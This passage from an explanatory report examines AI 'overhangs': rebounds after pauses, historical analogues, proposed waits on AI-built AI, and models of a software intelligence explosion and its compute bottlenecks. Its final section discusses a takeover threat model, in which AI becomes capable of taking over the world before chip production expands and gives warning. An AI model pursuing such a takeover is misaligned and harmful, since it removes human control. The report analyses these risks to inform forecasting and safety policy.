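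Altman's argument matches Shulman and Sandberg's, that AI arrives more abruptly if it arrives late, so he seems to have meant a hardware overhang. Some readers took it differently. One pointed out that companies could still greatly expand their computing power within a few years, so if AGI came very soon, it would arrive before that expansion and the overhang would be large. Another replied that if everyone put off work on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both readers could be right, because the first was describing a spending overhang and the second a hardware overhang.

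The objector then suggested distinguishing two kinds of ten-year delay. Researchers might work on AGI for ten years before they succeed, or they might stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once. Altman's sentence covers both, but a pause causes the overhang only in the second case. OpenAI also suggests in its statement that leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit how quickly they increase compute. That limit would leave some computing power unused, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to weigh this drawback against the benefit.

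A later commenter asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money to make more AI chips, as Altman was then doing, and suspected that the argument was a rationalization. That suspicion is reasonable, though chips that developers use immediately would add to an idle stock only if something later stopped developers from using them.

Readers of the statement also quoted a calculation by Christiano, who thought that time close to the arrival of powerful AI was worth much more for safety than time now. If faster progress takes away one year now and adds half a year later, it breaks even when the later time is twice as valuable. Christiano accepted this reasoning but thought that faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial on balance around the time of GPT-3.

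### Interruptions in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) looked for historical cases in which a pause led to a jump in progress. Heninger imagined a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities while hardware kept improving. After the ban, developers could immediately train much larger systems, and capabilities would quickly return to their old trend.

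Heninger looked through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on costs and production and one with 21 case studies of technological progress. A good example had to show steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. Something outside the technology had to cause the pause, and better inputs had to drive the recovery. These were the closest cases:

| Technology | What interrupted progress | What happened next |
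|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | The Second World War, from 1939 | Little progress until 1963, then two years of very fast growth with jet-powered cars |
| Optical cables | Engineers needed three design changes to work together | Rapid growth back to the old trend |
| Particle accelerators | Existing designs reached their limits | Rapid growth with each new design |
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920 to 1933 | Americans drank less than before; no usable data on production costs |
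| Nuclear power in the United States | Stricter safety regulation after the 1960s | Construction costs rose sharply |

Optical cables and particle accelerators both fit the pattern of an overhang, but the delay in each case came from the difficulty of the next design. In nuclear power, supporters of looser regulation hope prices will return to 1960s levels. If they believed in a full overhang, they would instead expect prices to fall at once to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

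Land speed records came closest to an overhang. Engineers kept improving jet engines for military aircraft during and after the Second World War, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. When a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly but stalled again just short of the old trend. The record had little economic or military value, so few people spent much on it. With more money at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

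In a forum discussion of the search, people also considered the United States navy between the world wars. Heninger thought something similar might have happened there, but no other great power's navy showed the pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

Heninger concluded that there were no good examples and offered several reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A year later scientists replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the ban. A ban also deters investors and leads students to choose other careers. Investment may return quickly once the ban ends, but rebuilding the workforce takes longer. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's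 inputs. This effect would be larger for AI, which is a major part of the market for graphics chips, than it was for racing cars, which were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

A commenter at AI Impacts objected that in many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. In AI the bottleneck may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Land speed records fit this objection rather well, because the engine makers had other customers and didn't depend on racing cars. Although the search covered several hundred graphs, very few of those technologies stopped for outside reasons while their main input kept improving, so it is limited evidence about how often a jump follows. It does support Heninger's more modest conclusion that a jump shouldn't be the default expectation.

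### What else stops during the pause?

The LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published in May 2024, disputes the claim that an overhang would make a pause do more harm than good. Its author says the claim depends on two assumptions. The first is that most progress on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend, has to come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that the rebound after a pause would be so fast that researchers would have less time to study such models than if nobody had paused. The author disputes only the second assumption.

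A pause affects nearly everything that improves AI. If developers can't train larger models, they order fewer chips, chipmakers invest less in new factories and designs, and fewer people enter the field. Much of the work missed during a pause also has to be done in sequence, so developers couldn't fit several years of it into a few months afterward. And if superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause delays it, however fast progress rebounds.

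One reply estimated how large the rebound might be after three years. The commenter assumed three new generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, for a factor of 64. Algorithms would improve at least as much, for another factor of 64. If the most a company would spend on one run doubled every year, that would add a factor of 8:

**64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768**

The commenter called a jump of about 32,000-fold a large and risky break. The hardware figure is much too high because it compares two Nvidia cards released two years apart but assumes a new generation every year. At the recent rates of 1.3x a year for price-performance and 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency, the three factors over three years would be 2.2, 27 and 8, for a total of about 475. That is still a very large jump, but developers would have made the same progress in three years without a pause.

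How much of it remains depends on what else stops.

| What continues during a three-year pause in large training runs | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Chips, algorithms and budgets all keep growing | 475-fold |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, but budgets don't grow | 59-fold |
| Only algorithms keep improving | 27-fold |
| Chips and algorithms improve half as fast, and budgets don't grow | 8-fold |
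| Only chips keep improving | 2.2-fold |
| Nothing improves | None |

At these rates, continued algorithm research matters much more than cheaper chips. A law that limits only the largest training runs would let companies keep looking for better algorithms in smaller experiments. One reader thought such a limit was the only pause we could realistically hope for, and that it would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. Current models were already valuable enough to support demand for chips and research, and companies that were behind could use the time to catch up.

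The post's author replied that chipmakers plan for expected demand. They had been too cautious to prevent a shortage even during a boom, so they would probably be even more cautious if their largest customers had to stop training bigger models. The other side answered that Nvidia also sells to gamers, that companies would need more and more chips to run existing models, and that the shortage might come from physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories.

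I think the critics were right about chips, at least for a short pause. Companies can later train models on chips they bought to serve customers, so the stock of chips can keep growing during a training pause. But the author is still right about time. The overhang is harmful only if developers use it up much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If the most important period would otherwise have lasted two years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months for researchers to lose much time. A company that already owns the chips might manage that, but one that has to order them probably couldn't.

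Another commenter wanted governments to pause chip factories instead. If a large factory opens five years late, the lost production takes longer to make up than lost work on software would. Fewer factories would do little about the factor of 27 from algorithms, but they would stop bigger budgets from buying more computing power.

The same commenter worried that limits on large models would push researchers towards a different design that learns from far less data, perhaps inspired by the brain. Such a design might let existing chips run much more capable AI, which would be a hardware overhang in the original sense. The post's author doubted that large companies were overlooking research directions so much better. A pause in large training runs would do nothing to prevent such a discovery.

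### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants slower progress but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He proposes five principles for new laws there, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

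The proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial".

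Waits this short can't build up much of an overhang in chips or budgets. Over 90 days, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency at their recent rates would raise effective compute by about 40%. If spending also grows fourfold a year, effective compute roughly doubles. Under the scaling law, doubling compute lowers a model's loss by about 3%. Even if a company had to stop all training for 90 days, the rebound would be tiny compared with the 475-fold jump after three years.

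The wait would leave the new model's research ability unused. Developers would have a finished model and the chips to run it, and would lack only permission to use it for AI research. They would lose little by waiting if the new model is only slightly better at research than the old one, but if it could make progress several times faster, a 90-day wait would hold back a lot of work, some of which could happen quickly afterwards.

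But the wait applies again to each new model. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year to help build their successors, and a 60-day wait about six, even before counting training time. Unlike a single long pause, it would slow a feedback loop in which each model quickly builds a better one, while holding back only one generation's worth of research at any time.

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses the word for a problem that progress itself creates, whereas opponents of a pause worry about what builds up when progress stops. Thompson considers the call for slower progress possibly sincere but also commercially convenient, because it would give the leading companies time to reduce the overhangs that their own advances create.

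### Better algorithms for a large stock of chips

The spending boom has filled data centers with AI chips. If AI systems could do AI research themselves, they might find much better algorithms, which developers could use on all of these chips at once. The chips would already exist and only the software would be missing, as in the original meaning of a hardware overhang. But these chips are in use, running today's software, and the overhang is what they could do with better software. This is close to the LessWrong wiki's definition.

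Sandberg did not make clear how extra copies of an AI would speed up research. In the newer argument, the speedup comes from AI systems doing research, so its supporters have had to estimate how much the extra researchers would help.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do everything human AI researchers do while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. A developer could soon run far more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones, and progress would speed up. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Better algorithms make the artificial researchers better and more numerous, but each improvement makes the next harder to find.

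Eth and Davidson compared how quickly AI software had improved with how quickly the number of researchers had grown. One estimate for language models had training efficiency doubling every eight months (range 5 to 14). The amount of text a dollar buys at a given quality had doubled every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which would be enough for progress to accelerate. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion and think it could produce dramatically better AI within months.

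Training time is an obvious obstacle, since each new model can take months. But a developer can also use better algorithms to train an equally good model faster. If training takes three months and efficiency doubles, the next run can reach the same level in six weeks. Developers who use all their gains this way don't get stronger models, so they have to divide the gains between speed and quality.

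An explosion of this kind would also weaken rules that rely on counting chips or training compute, because regulators could watch every data center and still miss a large change in what the chips could do.

### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to put numbers on this. They imagine that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labor. Its chips stay the same. The simulation depends mainly on three guesses:

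| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Doublings of software quality for each doubling of research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | about 10 |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores researchers getting in each other's way, r = 1.2 makes each doubling about 11% shorter. With r = 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and the speedup fades quickly. The model also lowers r as software approaches its limits.

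The range for the limits is an estimate of the size of the overhang, in the wiki's sense of the word. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first system able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce that by about four orders of magnitude, and better data and learning methods might reduce it by several more. They admit that this part involves a lot of guesswork.

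One forecast gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. "Progress" here means total progress at the recent pace, including the part that came from more compute. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to o3, a reasoning model. The forecast is much more cautious than Bostrom's view that a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could take days or weeks.

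The result depends heavily on the guess about the initial speedup. The model assumes that software caused half of recent progress, so software must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speedup evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, which alone gives a 60% chance that it is above 6 and a 17% chance that it is above 20. Their simulations give a 57% chance of three years of progress in one and an 18% chance of ten. Runs in which the feedback loop speeds up progress therefore seem to roughly balance runs in which progress slows down.

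The guess about the initial speedup rests mostly on opinions. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that this kind of automation would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The numbers probably underestimate total progress in one respect, since a real company would keep buying chips.

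### Could experiments hold it back?

AI researchers usually have to try an idea to find out whether it works, and experiments use compute. Even millions of artificial researchers might end up waiting for the same chips. Economists have a formula for this kind of bottleneck, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

**Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

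Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labor, each set to 1 at today's level. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labor can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, and with K fixed at 1 the pace can't rise above

**(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)**

For ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. The table also shows the pace with 900 times as much labor, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, and with a million times as much.

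| ρ | 900 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | No limit |

Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. It argued that with a bottleneck this strong, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

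Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. The economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a 900-fold change is a huge extrapolation. They measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. They also mostly cover short periods, and firms given more time can reorganize to make better use of extra labor. AI researchers might reorganize within days or weeks.

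Another reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is evidence against the possible objection that only experiments of that size matter.

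This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because the total compute available to researchers grew enormously over the same decade. Researchers' guesses about how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress also differ. Those in one set of interviews expected 40%, while Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a guess of 60% in a forum discussion.

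Forethought's note estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and suggests that differences within this range matter little at first. By the formula, though, they already matter quite a lot with 900 times the labor, which gives a pace of 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 30 when ρ is 0. With a million times the labor, the paces are 24 and 1,000. The note tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

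### Choosing experiments well

According to Forethought's note, a large supply of artificial researchers could also ease the bottleneck by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping experiments early where possible.

In the formula, learning twice as much from each experiment has the same effect as doubling compute. With ρ = −0.2, it would raise the highest possible pace from 32 to 64. But choosing experiments better only helps until few of them are wasted, so these gains can't continue forever.

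Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work that researchers handed to AI.

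### Buying more of the chips that exist

In a related post, Greenblatt and Mallen consider whether AI could become capable of taking over the world before anyone had used AI to increase chip production more than tenfold. Expanding production that much takes new factories and many outside companies, so it would be slow and would give the rest of the world warning. If developers don't need that expansion, there may be much less warning.

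One way to do without it is a software intelligence explosion. Another is for a developer to attract investors with its earnings or an impressive demonstration and buy many more chips from existing factories, including those that now make other kinds of chips. Greenblatt and Mallen note that people sometimes call this a "hardware overhang". In this report's terms, it is closer to a spending overhang, because the developer already has a method that works but lacks the money to use it on a larger scale. It also resembles the AI Impacts definition, in which someone has to divert hardware to AI, because the developer buys chips that other customers would have used.

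Greenblatt thought it was about 75% likely that this level of capability could be reached without the tenfold expansion, if AI systems that outperform the best human experts arrive before 2040, and about 60% likely that it actually would be. These figures cover all the routes, so they don't show how much buying chips contributes. In the comments, Greenblatt gave a software-only explosion roughly even odds of being feasible, and later marked part of the supporting calculation as wrong. Another commenter expected chips, algorithms and budgets to keep growing together, as they had in the past, and saw no reason for algorithms to pull far ahead at this particular level.

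The post's figures also imply a limit on how many more AI chips existing factories could make. AI chips took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, so devoting all of it to AI would raise AI chip output less than sevenfold. The training compute of language models has recently grown 5x a year, and at that pace it rises by the same amount in about 14 months. A single developer could gain more than this by outbidding its rivals, but only by leaving them with fewer chips.
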